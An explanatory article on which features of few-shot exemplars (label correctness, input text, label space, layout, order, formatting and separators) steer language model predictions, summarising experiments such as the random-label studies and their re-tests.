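# Which features of few-shot exemplars steer a language model

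## Few-shot prompts and the ways an exemplar can be flawed

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It gains this ability in pretraining, when an optimisation procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. A prompt is the text that a user then gives the finished model to continue. A few-shot prompt contains a handful of solved examples ahead of the problem that the user wants solved. The method became popular after Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and tested it on more than two dozen datasets without any further training. A short prompt of this kind, for sorting reviews by sentiment, could look like this:

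```
Review: The soup was cold and the waiter forgot us.
Sentiment: negative

Review: A warm, funny film that I would happily see again.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The plot drags and the ending makes no sense.
Sentiment:
```

Each of the two solved reviews is an exemplar (many papers say "demonstration"), and the unsolved review at the end is the query. In-context learning means doing a task using only the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 exemplars, because GPT-3 could not take in more text at once. They also ran the model with only a plain-language instruction and no exemplars, which they called zero-shot. A model's score on the same queries without exemplars is its zero-shot baseline.

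The answers that a task allows make up its label space, here "positive" and "negative". In many classification experiments the model does not write freely. The researcher reads off the probability that the model gives to each allowed label and takes the highest:

prediction = argmax over *y* in *C* of P(*y* | *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ, *x*)

where *C* is the label space, the pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) are the *k* exemplars and *x* is the query. Gold labels are the correct ones. Random labels are draws from the label space that take no account of the review beside them. Flipped labels reverse the gold labels systematically, so that every complaint carries "positive" and every compliment "negative". Whichever labels the exemplars carry, the researcher normally grades the answers to the queries against gold labels.

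A model's pretrained prior is the set of predictions it would make about a task without the exemplars. For such a prompt, the model can draw on its training text, which very probably included many reviews, and words like "positive" near praise. Many models have also gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. This changes the weights and can therefore change the prior, so experimenters try to compare models with and without instruction tuning.

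Exemplars could help such a model in two quite different ways. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call them task recognition and task learning. In task recognition the model uses the exemplars to identify a task that it can already do, and then applies its prior. In task learning it picks up a new input-to-label rule from the exemplars themselves. Pan and colleagues give the distinction a formal edge. If only task recognition is at work, then

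P(*y* | *x*, {(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)}) = P(*y* | *x*, {*x*ᵢ}, {*y*ᵢ})

The left side conditions on the exemplars as pairs. The right side conditions on the inputs and the labels separately, with no record of which label belonged to which input. If the two sides are equal, shuffling the labels among the reviews should make no difference. Brown and colleagues had already raised the issue as an open question in 2020. They thought of it as a spectrum, in which translation must come from pretraining, while unscrambling words looks more like something the model works out when it reads the prompt. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting methods, warns for the same reason that the word "learn" in "in-context learning" can mislead.

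### Exemplars with written reasoning

For problems that take several steps, the exemplar can contain the working as well as the answer:

```
Problem: A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left?
Solution: Four trays of 6 rolls make 24 rolls. 24 - 9 = 15. The answer is 15.
```

Problem: A hall has 30 chairs. Staff take out 12 and bring in 5. How many chairs are in the hall?
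Solution:
```

The text between the question and the final answer is the rationale. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced prompts whose exemplars include one in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote eight exemplars by hand and used the same eight for four of their five sets of arithmetic problems. A model that continues the pattern writes out its own steps before giving a number. Prompt writers later replaced the worked exemplars with a plain request to reason step by step, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The older form still has an advantage for experimenters, who can see the rationale and introduce an error into one step without changing the rest.

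Problems can also contain a distractor, a true but irrelevant statement. "The bakery opened 11 years ago" would be one: it adds a number that the solver must not use. (Some papers use the word differently. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, mean by it a rival property of the input that predicts the label as well as the intended one does.)

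### What can vary in a set of exemplars

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which prompted most of the experiments with random labels, distinguishes four features of an exemplar that might matter: the input text, the label space, the pairing of inputs with labels, and the layout. Work on other kinds of prompts adds the order of the exemplars, their rationales, and their resemblance to the query.

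| Feature | A change that targets it in the prompts above |
|---|---|
| Input text | Put sentences from unrelated news articles in place of the reviews |
| Label space | Write "lantern" and "gravel" instead of "positive" and "negative" |
| Pairing of inputs with labels | Keep the reviews and the two labels, but match them at random |
| Layout | List the reviews without any labels, or the labels without any reviews |
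| Order | Show the film review before the restaurant review |
| Rationale | Delete the baker's arithmetic, or make one step of it false |
| Resemblance to the query | Use only reviews of kitchen appliances when the query concerns a film |

The order of the exemplars can change how well a prompt works, even when the exemplars themselves stay the same. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) reports that, for the same model, the same exemplars can give results at chance level in one order and competitive with supervised training in another. Wei and colleagues cite a measurement of GPT-3 on film reviews in which reordering alone moved accuracy between 54.3% and 93.4%. If an experiment damaged the labels and reshuffled the exemplars at the same time, researchers could easily mistake one effect for the other, so they average over several random draws and orders. Schulhoff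 and colleagues also list the number of exemplars and the balance of labels among them, which need the same care. Ten exemplars of one class and two of another may bias the model towards the larger class even if every label is right.

### Four kinds of flaw

Exemplars can be *wrong at random*, as when a tired annotator mislabels a few items or a researcher picks every label randomly. These errors follow no rule, so they contain no pattern for a model to learn.

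Exemplars can also be *wrong systematically*, meaning that their errors follow a rule. Flipped labels are one example, and a set of rationales in which every solution adds where it should multiply would be another. A model could learn the rule and apply it to the query. In a two-way task, a model that did so perfectly would get every answer wrong by the gold labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) point out in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* that a score well below 50% in such a test is a sign that the exemplars have had a strong effect.

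The review prompt at the top of this section has a different flaw, although both its labels are correct. Its negative review is about a restaurant and its positive review is about a film, so the exemplars fit both sorting by sentiment and sorting by subject. They are *correct but ambiguous between two tasks*, and the two rules disagree on the query, a complaint about a film. In this prompt the label words strongly suggest sentiment. Si and colleagues removed that hint by using "1" and "0" as labels. In their tests, if *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the two rules, every exemplar satisfies *y* = *h*₁(*x*) = *h*₂(*x*), while every query satisfies *h*₁(*x*) ≠ *h*₂(*x*), so the model's answers show which rule it followed. Neither rule is the true one, because a user could have had either in mind.

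Lastly, exemplars can be *correct but unlike the query*, which makes them a poor guide to it. For example, all eight exemplars might be one-step sums when the query needs four steps, or they might use every number given when the query contains an irrelevant one.

These kinds of flaws can overlap. A badly chosen set of exemplars is often ambiguous as well, and a systematic error in three out of sixteen exemplars may look accidental.

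### Why random labels are often right

Some randomly assigned labels are correct by chance. If each label is drawn uniformly from *m* allowed labels, the expected share of correct ones is 1/*m*. In a prompt with sixteen exemplars, a usual number in this research, that means an average of eight correct labels for a two-way task and about five for a three-way task. In the two-way case, only about one set in five has exactly eight correct labels, and about one in thirteen has at least twelve right or at least twelve wrong. This variation is another reason to average over many draws.

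On a two-way task, random labels give on average no evidence about which label goes with which kind of review, while flipped labels are evidence against the correct rule. Jerry Wei and colleagues therefore treat random labels as the midpoint of a scale from no labels flipped to all labels flipped, and they leave a six-way dataset out of that experiment. With more than two labels, each input has several wrong answers, so making every label wrong does not define a single reversed rule.

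Imbalanced datasets also complicate random labeling. Suppose that nine posts in ten are harmless and one is hateful. If labels are drawn evenly from the two options, half are still correct on average, but the balance of labels also shifts from nine-to-one to roughly one-to-one, so correctness and balance change together. Drawing labels in the true proportions preserves the balance, but 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them are then correct on average, so few labels are corrupted.

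### Ablations, baselines and the share of the gain kept

An ablation is an experiment that removes or spoils one part of a system and measures what changes. Jason Wei and colleagues used one in their 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting to examine why rationales might help. In one version, the exemplars contained only the equation, with no explanation in words. In another, a row of dots replaced the reasoning, so the model produced extra text before answering but no steps. A third version put the reasoning after the answer, so the model could not use it to reach the answer. Each version kept one possible explanation and removed the others.

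The features of labeled exemplars are harder to change separately. If a researcher replaces a restaurant review with a sentence from a news article, the new sentence has no correct sentiment label, so changing the input text also breaks the pairing between input and label. Comparing this prompt with the intact one would mix the two effects. The fair comparison is with a prompt that has real reviews and random labels, because the pairing is broken in both and only the input text differs. Min and colleagues set up their comparisons this way.

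The size of an effect also depends on what one measures it against. A drop of six points means little if the exemplars had raised the score by forty, and a great deal if they had raised it by seven. The share of the gain kept puts the drop on a common scale:

share of the gain kept = (score with damaged exemplars − baseline) / (score with intact exemplars − baseline)

A hypothetical model scores 50% with no exemplars, 80% with gold-labeled exemplars and 74% with randomly labeled ones. Gold labels raise the score by 30 points and random labels raise it by 24, so random labels keep 24/30, or 80%, of the gain. If the same model had scored 70% without exemplars, the same six-point drop would leave 4 points out of 10, or 40%.

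The usual baseline is the zero-shot score for labels, and the score with exemplars that contain only questions and answers for rationales. The second baseline shows what the reasoning adds. With a zero-shot baseline, the measured effect of the rationales would include whatever the model gains from seeing a few problems of the right type.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) defines the complement of the share kept, which is the share of the gain *lost* when random labels replace gold ones, and limits it to values between 0 and 1. The limit keeps comparisons tidy but hides two informative cases. If the intact exemplars helped, a share kept above 1 means the damaged exemplars did better than the intact ones, and a negative share kept means they did worse than no exemplars. The ratio also becomes unstable when intact exemplars barely help, because the divisor is then close to zero.

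"Zero-shot" prompts also differ between studies. Brown and colleagues gave the model an instruction in words, while several of the label experiments gave it only the query. A model that knows neither the task nor the label words will tend to do badly, and a low baseline makes any exemplars look useful, even damaged ones. When damaged exemplars keep a high share of the gain, the result is therefore stronger evidence if the baseline prompt also stated the task.

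### Copying, inferring or ignoring

All these experiments bear on whether a model given a flawed exemplar copies what the prompt shows, infers what the writer meant, or mostly ignores the flawed part. Suppose that every label in a review prompt is flipped and the query is a complaint. A model that copies the displayed rule answers "positive", while one that ignores the labels and relies on its prior answers "negative". Inference could lead to either answer, depending on whether the labels look more like mistakes or a deliberate code. One reversed label among sixteen is probably a mistake, but sixteen reversed labels are hard to explain as mistakes. Bayesian accounts treat this inference as weighing hypotheses about the task, which does not require the model to represent a person with intentions.

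A single answer to a single prompt therefore cannot distinguish between the three possibilities. Varying how many exemplars are wrong, and how consistently, can help, as can choosing queries for which the candidate rules give different answers. The same model could also follow some features of the exemplars and not others, for example by copying their layout but taking its labels from its prior.

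## Random labels in classification prompts

If a model's answers come from its pretrained prior, replacing the exemplars' correct labels with random ones should lower its accuracy only slightly. Min and colleagues tested this in 2022 on six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights. Five had only ordinary pretraining: GPT-2 Large, GPT-J, two fairseq models, and GPT-3. The sixth, MetaICL, is GPT-2 Large with extra training in using exemplars. The researchers obtained each model's answers by both direct and channel scoring, and several results depend on the scoring method.

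### Direct and channel scoring

Direct scoring is the procedure from the previous section, in which the researcher compares the probabilities of the allowed labels after the query.

Channel scoring turns this around. Each exemplar has its label ahead of its text, the prompt ends with a candidate label, and the researcher measures how probable the text of the query is after that label. For the complaint about a dragging plot, this means computing the probability of the whole sentence once after "negative" and once after "positive", then choosing the label that makes the sentence more probable. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, justified the method by Bayes' rule:

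P(*y* | *x*) = P(*x* | *y*) P(*y*) / P(*x*)

P(*x*) is the same for every label, and the method assumes that all labels are equally likely beforehand, so only P(*x* | *y*) can separate them. With exemplars in the prompt, the rule becomes

prediction = argmax over *y* in *C* of P(*x* | *y*₁, *x*₁, …, *y*ₖ, *x*ₖ, *y*)

Under direct scoring, the model predicts the label from the query, while under channel scoring it is given the label and predicts every word of the query. On eleven datasets with GPT-2, the best channel method beat the best direct one by 3.1 points in average accuracy and by 7.2 points in worst-case accuracy, the lowest score across different draws of exemplars and wordings of the labels. The gap was much wider for plain few-shot prompts. On SST-2, a two-way classification task on film reviews where guessing gives about 50%, direct scoring averaged 58.9% and channel scoring 85.0%.

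### What random labels cost

The 2022 experiment used 26 datasets. Sixteen were classification tasks, such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech or deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, and ten were multiple-choice tasks. Every prompt contained sixteen exemplars, and Min and colleagues repeated each run with five draws of exemplars. For GPT-3 and the larger fairseq model (13 billion weights), they had the resources for only six datasets and three draws, so there is less evidence for the largest models.

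They compared prompts with no exemplars, prompts whose exemplars had gold labels, and prompts whose exemplars had labels drawn uniformly from the label space. In a multiple-choice task, the random label is one of the question's own options. An exemplar that asks what creates a valley might therefore give "feet" as the answer instead of "water".

Random labels lost between 0 and 5 points against gold labels, on average 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. (The multiple-choice points are accuracy. The classification points are macro-F1, a score that penalises both missed and false detections of each label and then averages over the labels, so that rare labels count as much as common ones.)

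Some of these small losses mean little. Under direct scoring, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the smaller fairseq model were no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with gold labels, so random labels could hardly lower their accuracy there. With channel scoring, the larger fairseq model did better in classification without exemplars than with gold-labeled ones. Min and colleagues gave these settings less weight in the rest of their analysis.

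Random draws leave some labels correct, so the researchers also lowered the share of correct labels step by step from 100% to 0%, drawing each wrong label from the remaining options. They did this with MetaICL and GPT-J on nine of the datasets, using channel scoring for classification and direct scoring for multiple choice. With every label wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of the gain in classification and 100% in multiple choice, and GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice. In classification, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no exemplars.

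Three of the five classification datasets in this test have only two labels, so making every label wrong there is the same as flipping them. A model that faithfully followed the displayed rule would have fallen far below chance on those three. MetaICL plainly did not follow it. GPT-J's loss suggests that the pairing had some influence on it, but not enough to override the prior. (Some larger models react much more strongly to flipped labels, as a later section describes.)

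Random labels lowered scores by 0.8 to 1.6 points regardless of the number of exemplars, except in classification with only four exemplars, where the drop was 4.4 points. Scores also rose very little beyond eight exemplars, whether the labels were gold or random. In ordinary supervised training, by contrast, adding a few labeled items to such a small set helps a great deal. Min and colleagues suggest that a larger set mainly helps a learner match inputs to labels, while a handful of exemplars is enough to show what the inputs, labels and layout look like.

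The prompt without exemplars contained only the query, which may have lowered the baseline and so inflated the shares of the gain kept with random labels. The gap between gold and random labels does not depend on the baseline, and it also stayed small when the researchers switched to hand-written templates, some of which stated the task with a phrase like "True or False?".

### Which features produce the gain

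Exemplars with wrong labels still helped, so something else in them must have been useful. To find it, Min and colleagues started with randomly labeled prompts and damaged one more feature at a time, again using MetaICL and GPT-J.

| Further damage | Direct scoring | Channel scoring |
|---|---|---|
| News sentences in place of the task's inputs | 3 to 16 points lost by GPT-J, almost nothing by MetaICL | 3 to 16 points lost by both models |
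| Random English words in place of the task's labels | 5 to 16 points lost | 0 to 2 points lost, sometimes a small gain |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Close to or below the score with no exemplars | Close to or below the score with no exemplars |

To test the role of input text, the researchers used sentences from a large collection of news pages as exemplar inputs, choosing ones similar in length to the query. A prompt for judging the sentiment of financial news could then contain the description of a colour lithograph, labeled "neutral". On multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J with direct scoring did worse with these exemplars than with none. Min and colleagues think input text of the right kind helps because it makes the prompt more like pretraining text, where a passage normally follows other text of the same kind.

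The test of the label space replaced the task's labels with an equal number of random words, so "unanimity" and "wave" could replace "positive" and "negative". This hurt direct scoring more than channel scoring because direct scoring requires the model to produce a label word, and the exemplars normally show it which words are available. In channel scoring, the model never produces the label. Multiple-choice tasks suffered too, although they have no fixed set of labels. The researchers guess that the answer options within a dataset resemble each other (one dataset is full of objects like "bolts" and "screws"), so even a wrong option shows what an answer looks like.

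The layout result is probably the most surprising of the three. Listing real inputs without labels, or real labels without inputs, helped little or not at all, but filling in the missing half with random text restored most of the benefit. With direct scoring and random news sentences paired with random labels, MetaICL kept 95% of the gain in classification and 82% in multiple choice. With channel scoring and real inputs paired with random English words, MetaICL kept 82% in classification and 86% in multiple choice, and GPT-J kept 87% and 75%. Alternating inputs and answers apparently prompts the model to complete the query in the same way.

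Another variant used the query itself as the input of all sixteen exemplars, each with a random label. This prompt did worse than most of the others, even though its inputs matched the query exactly. Min and colleagues suspect that a text repeated sixteen times functions more like a separator between the labels than like an input.

### MetaICL and two senses of "learning"

Random labels lowered MetaICL's score by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, the smallest loss of any model in the experiment, which is odd given how it was trained. In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 Large further on a large collection of tasks. Each training step draws *k* + 1 solved examples from one task, gives the model the first *k* and the input of the last, and adjusts the weights to make the last label more probable. In the channel version, the model is given the last label and has to produce the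 input. The test tasks did not overlap with the training tasks. When the training tasks had plenty of data and the test tasks had little, the extra training raised the average score from 38.2 to 43.3 with direct scoring and from 43.1 to 49.1 with channel scoring.

In 2021 Min and colleagues described MetaICL as learning to recover the semantics of a task from its exemplars. The later experiment is hard to reconcile with that description, at least if the semantics of a task include which inputs get which labels. The pairing of inputs with labels had little influence on MetaICL under either direct or channel scoring. The kind of input text also had little influence under direct scoring, as did the label words under channel scoring.

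Min and colleagues hypothesized in 2022 that the extra training encourages the model to use whatever is easiest to exploit and ignore the rest. In their view, the layout is easier to exploit than the pairing of inputs with labels, and the kind of text the model has to produce is easier to exploit than the kind it only reads. The training procedure may well have rewarded this. The training exemplars carried the datasets' own labels, so a model that could recognise a task from its layout and label words would often predict the last label correctly without checking how the exemplars were paired. No experiment in the paper tests this hypothesis directly.

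Min and colleagues argue that whether the models *learn* from a prompt depends on how learning is defined. They conclude that the models do not learn new tasks in the strict sense, which is picking up how the exemplars pair inputs with labels. The models do learn in a broader sense that includes adapting to a task's inputs, labels and layout and so predicting more accurately. The strict sense is close to what the previous section called task learning, and much of the broader sense is task recognition.

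The data do not fully support the strict conclusion that the pairing of inputs and labels has no effect, because GPT-J's loss of nearly 10 points in classification would then be difficult to explain. A more cautious reading is that, for these models and tasks, the pairing added little to what the prior supplied.

If that reading is right, a few-shot prompt may not help with a task whose input-to-label rule the model did not learn in pretraining, since the exemplars would have no learned rule to call up. It would also mean that a user with no labeled data can get close to the score of a correctly labeled few-shot prompt by attaching arbitrary labels to unlabeled inputs.

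### Where the averages hide larger effects

The effect of random labels varied considerably by dataset. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on financial_phrasebank, a collection of financial news sentences, when random labels replaced gold ones, and some of the hate-speech datasets also showed noticeable gaps. An average of 2.6 points can combine many tasks where labels hardly matter with a few where they matter a lot.

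Drawing the random labels in the proportions of the training data, instead of uniformly, narrowed the gap further. With channel scoring in classification, the gap fell from 1.9 to 1.3 points for MetaICL and from 5.0 to 3.5 points for GPT-J. Part of the original loss may have come from uniform sampling distorting the balance of labels. But on an unbalanced dataset, proportional sampling also makes more labels correct, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

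Min and colleagues also point out that they used only established natural-language benchmarks. A model may depend more on the labels in artificial tasks, where its prior is less useful. Min and colleagues did not test tasks with free-form answers, because replacing a written answer with a random one would change both the kind of answer shown and its pairing with the input. After the first version of their paper appeared, other researchers re-tested label correctness and found larger effects, which the next section covers.

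### Order, label balance and the last label

A model can be insensitive to whether labels are correct and still respond strongly to which label is most common or comes last. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed this strong response in *Calibrate Before Use*, using prompts whose labels were all correct. They took ten sets of four film reviews from SST-2 and ran a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on every order of each set. The previous section's measurement of reordered film reviews comes from this paper.

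Two biases explained much of the variation. The model favoured the label that occurred most often among the exemplars (majority-label bias) and labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias). After two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, it was heavily biased towards "negative". After three positive reviews followed by one negative, nearly 90% of its answers were "negative", so recency bias outweighed majority-label bias.

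The majority-label bias also explains how one correct exemplar can lower accuracy. On DBPedia, a dataset with fourteen topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% without exemplars to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues traced such drops to the model repeating the exemplar's label.

The model also copied answers from the prompt when they were facts instead of class labels. On a set of fill-in-the-blank questions with four exemplars, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although repeating was correct only 24.7% of the time. The model overused the first two answers by 8.5 and 8.3 points and the last two by 14.3 and 16.1.

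A third tendency comes from the label words. GPT-3 predicted the DBPedia topic "book" eleven times as often as "artist", although the two are equally frequent in the data, and it generally predicted topics more often when their names were common on the web.

These biases mostly shift the model's answers towards one label and leave its ability to tell the inputs apart intact. For one sentiment prompt, the model called too many reviews positive under the usual 50% cut-off, but a cut-off of 68% would have given 94% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed a correction that needs no labeled data. They put a meaningless query such as "N/A" after the exemplars, record the probability of each label, and divide the later predictions by it:

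corrected score of *y* = P(*y* | exemplars, query) / P(*y* | exemplars, "N/A")

With one two-exemplar prompt, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Suppose it then scores a real query 60% positive and 40% negative. Dividing each score by the same label's probability for "N/A" gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes to "negative". Across the tasks tested, this correction raised average accuracy by as much as 30 points.

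However, the correction does not remove the effect of order. In the experiments in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, most of the failing orders also produced lopsided answers, and the correction raised the scores, but the differences between orders remained large. No order worked well in general. One order of four film reviews gave 88.7% accuracy with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion weights and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. When the researchers ranked all 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05.

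Scores varied less in the larger model on some tasks. For film reviews, their standard deviation was 10.7 points in the smaller GPT-3 and 0.6 points in the larger. On a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, the larger model still varied by 7.3 points around an average of 71.2%. The researchers tested this model with only two sets of exemplars, in twelve orders each, so these figures are rough. More recently, *Order Matters* (2025) compared the effects of reordering exemplars and choosing different ones. It again found that order matters considerably and that universally good orders are hard to identify.

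These findings count against the idea that a model works out what the writer of the prompt intended. Four correctly labeled reviews provide the same evidence about the task in any order. An ideal reasoner who treated them as independent examples would multiply the support that each gives to a hypothesis, and the order of multiplication does not change the product. A model whose accuracy drops from good to chance level when the examples are reshuffled is doing something else, at least in part, and the preference for recent labels looks more like copying.

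### The label of a single exemplar

With only one exemplar there is no order to vary, so the influence of its label is easier to see. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) measured this influence in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). They tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion weights on three datasets, all of which use the label "entailment" when the hypothesis follows. MNLI also has the labels "contradiction" and "neutral", while the other two datasets have just one alternative to entailment. For each label, they used ten different, correctly labeled exemplars.

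An entailment exemplar gave the best score in eleven of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, though not all of these advantages were statistically significant. Excluding one model that gave almost every MNLI example the same label, Dikaios and colleagues found significant differences between entailment and another label in six combinations, across four models. The fifth model, Mistral 7B, showed no significant effect on any dataset.

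The researchers also compared how often each label appeared in the models' answers and in the gold labels. They used the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change label for the two distributions to match. For Llama 3.2 on MNLI, the distance after a single correct exemplar was 0.278 when the exemplar was an entailment, 0.320 when it was a contradiction and 0.607 when it was neutral.

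Without exemplars, the distance for the same model was 0.260, lower than in any of the three one-exemplar conditions. Gemma 2 showed the same pattern on MNLI, where its distance was 0.014 without exemplars and 0.062 with an entailment exemplar. For Llama 3.1, adding an entailment exemplar instead lowered the distance from 0.141 to 0.007. So an entailment exemplar was usually the best single exemplar, but it did not always produce a better balance than a prompt without exemplars.

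Dikaios and colleagues do not know why entailment has this advantage. They suggest that entailment exemplars carry more useful information for telling the labels apart. The wording of their prompt may also have contributed, because it asks whether the premise *entails* the hypothesis. A question about contradiction might have favoured a different exemplar. They leave other prompt wordings and label words to future work and did not vary the order of exemplars in their longer prompts.

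### Wording, spacing and separators

The template around the exemplars also matters. Zhao and colleagues wrote fourteen more templates for the film reviews, including questions and answers, conversations and imitations of web pages, some with different label names. Some templates scored higher than others on average, but with every template the score still varied widely with the choice of exemplars.

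Those templates changed the wording, so a model could reasonably have read them differently. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the wording, the exemplars and their order fixed. They changed only formatting that doesn't affect meaning: capitalization, spacing, numbering style, and the marks between a field's name and its content. For instance, "Passage: …" could become "PASSAGE - …". For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats and recorded the spread, the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

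The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more exemplars and instruction tuning did not eliminate the spread. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so the choice of format could change which of two models scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one format, a different format gave the other model an advantage of at least two points about 14% of the time.

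The 7.5-point spread between formats and the 2.6-point drop from random labels in classification measure different things, so they do not show that punctuation matters more than correct labels. The spread is the difference between the best and worst of ten formats and can only grow as one adds formats, whereas the drop is a difference between averages. Sclar and colleagues' results do give a reason to repeat label experiments in several formats. Min and colleagues compared gold and random labels fairly by using the same format for both, but the gap could differ in formats they did not try.

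Newer models remain sensitive to such details. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates exemplars, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from history to science, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. A larger model can be even more sensitive. On a test of common-sense questions, the gap was 29.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about 40 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

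GPT-4o scored 78.59% on MMLU with "@" between the exemplars and 32.97% with "?". Its average over all 30 separator characters was 69.30%, much nearer the best score than the worst, so the 45.6-point gap comes more from a few very bad separators than from general instability. A question mark may be especially confusing as a separator in a prompt full of questions. Some of the loss could also come from answers in the wrong form, since the models wrote their answers freely in this test. Sclar and colleagues had found larger spreads when they graded a model's written answers than when they compared the probabilities of the allowed answers.

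Su and colleagues also found that stating in the prompt which character separated the exemplars made the models more robust to the choice of separator and raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

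## Re-tests that found correct labels do matter

In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues objected that the average loss in the random-label experiment was small, but the losses on some datasets were much larger. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points depending on whether the exemplars' labels were all correct or all wrong. They also argued that Min and colleagues had generalized from too narrow a range of set-ups.

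### Sensitivity and the label effect ratio

To avoid judging by eye whether a drop is small, Yoo and colleagues defined two measures. For the one they call sensitivity, they build prompts with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% correct labels and fit a straight line to the scores:

*y* = β₀ + β₁*s*

Here *y* is the score, *s* is the percentage of correct labels, and the slope β₁ is the sensitivity. A sensitivity of 0.2 means the score falls by 0.2 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels, or by 20 points if all the labels change from correct to wrong.

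The Ground-truth Label Effect Ratio (GLER) is their name for the share of the gain lost:

GLER = (gold − random) / (gold − zero-shot)

Subtracting it from one gives the share of the gain kept:

1 − GLER = [(gold − zero-shot) − (gold − random)] / (gold − zero-shot) = (random − zero-shot) / (gold − zero-shot)

The identity fails when limiting the GLER to between 0 and 1 changes its value, as happens for GPT-J on the film reviews of SST-2. The model scored 75.5% without exemplars, 90.3% with gold labels and 53.6% with random labels. The unclipped GLER is 36.7/14.8, or about 2.5, so the share of the gain kept is about −1.5. With random labels, the model scored about 22 points lower than it did without exemplars. The clipped GLER is 1, the same value a model would get if random labels only returned it to its zero-shot score.

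Yoo and colleagues kept the original experiment's sixteen exemplars and five random draws, and worked mainly with GPT-J and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX. But they measured accuracy instead of macro-F1. They also used seventeen classification datasets and mostly direct scoring, whereas the original test with gradually fewer correct labels used five classification datasets and channel scoring. Two smaller differences were that they used different templates and did not adjust for label length.

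With this set-up, the sensitivity (slope) across all datasets was as high as 0.309. In a two-way task, random labels are right about half the time, so that slope predicts that using them would lower performance by about 15 points, compared with an average of 2.6 in the original classification results. Slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly negative, meaning wrong labels helped a little, to 0.815 for hate speech.

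### Wrong pairings or wrong proportions

The hate-speech result could reflect the majority-label bias described in the previous section. About nine in ten posts in that dataset are harmless, so reversing every label turns a prompt with mostly "harmless" labels into one with mostly "hateful" labels. That could push the model towards "hateful" even if the pairing of posts with labels had no effect.

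Yoo and colleagues also ran a fairer test of the pairing, in which they shuffled the gold labels among the sixteen exemplars and so kept the labels' proportions the same. The table shows GPT-NeoX's accuracy in percent on five of their datasets and the simple average over all seventeen.

| Dataset | No exemplars | Gold labels | Uniform random labels | Shuffled labels | All labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
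| hate_speech18 | 89.5 | 85.0 | 71.3 | 89.5 | 13.2 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 74.5 | 88.3 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 70.7 |
| TREC (types of question) | 21.2 | 67.4 | 42.6 | 36.2 | 34.8 |
| financial_phrasebank | 21.9 | 80.2 | 33.6 | 57.6 | 25.0 |
| medical_questions_pairs | 49.5 | 51.9 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 49.3 |
| Average of all seventeen | 43.4 | 63.2 | 47.4 | 55.9 | 34.2 |

On hate_speech18, shuffled labels did better than gold ones. The macro-F1 scores explain why. A program that called every post harmless would get 89.5% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 47.2, which is almost exactly what GPT-NeoX got with no exemplars and with shuffled labels. With gold labels its macro-F1 was 47.3, so it was hardly any better at finding the hateful posts. The collapse to 13.2% therefore looks mostly like a switch from nearly always answering "harmless" to nearly always answering "hateful". The most dramatic number in the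 paper is weak evidence about the pairing of inputs with labels. (The averages in its tables also imply a somewhat lower slope for this dataset, about 0.75 for GPT-NeoX.)

Yoo and colleagues suspected a problem of this kind and repeated the test on four imbalanced datasets with equal numbers of exemplars for each label, so that reversing the labels left the proportions unchanged. Sensitivity averaged 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J, compared with about 0.63 and 0.58 with the natural proportions, judging by the full results for the same datasets. The change in proportions seems to account for about 70% of the effect in GPT-NeoX and nearly half in GPT-J, but the remainder is substantial.

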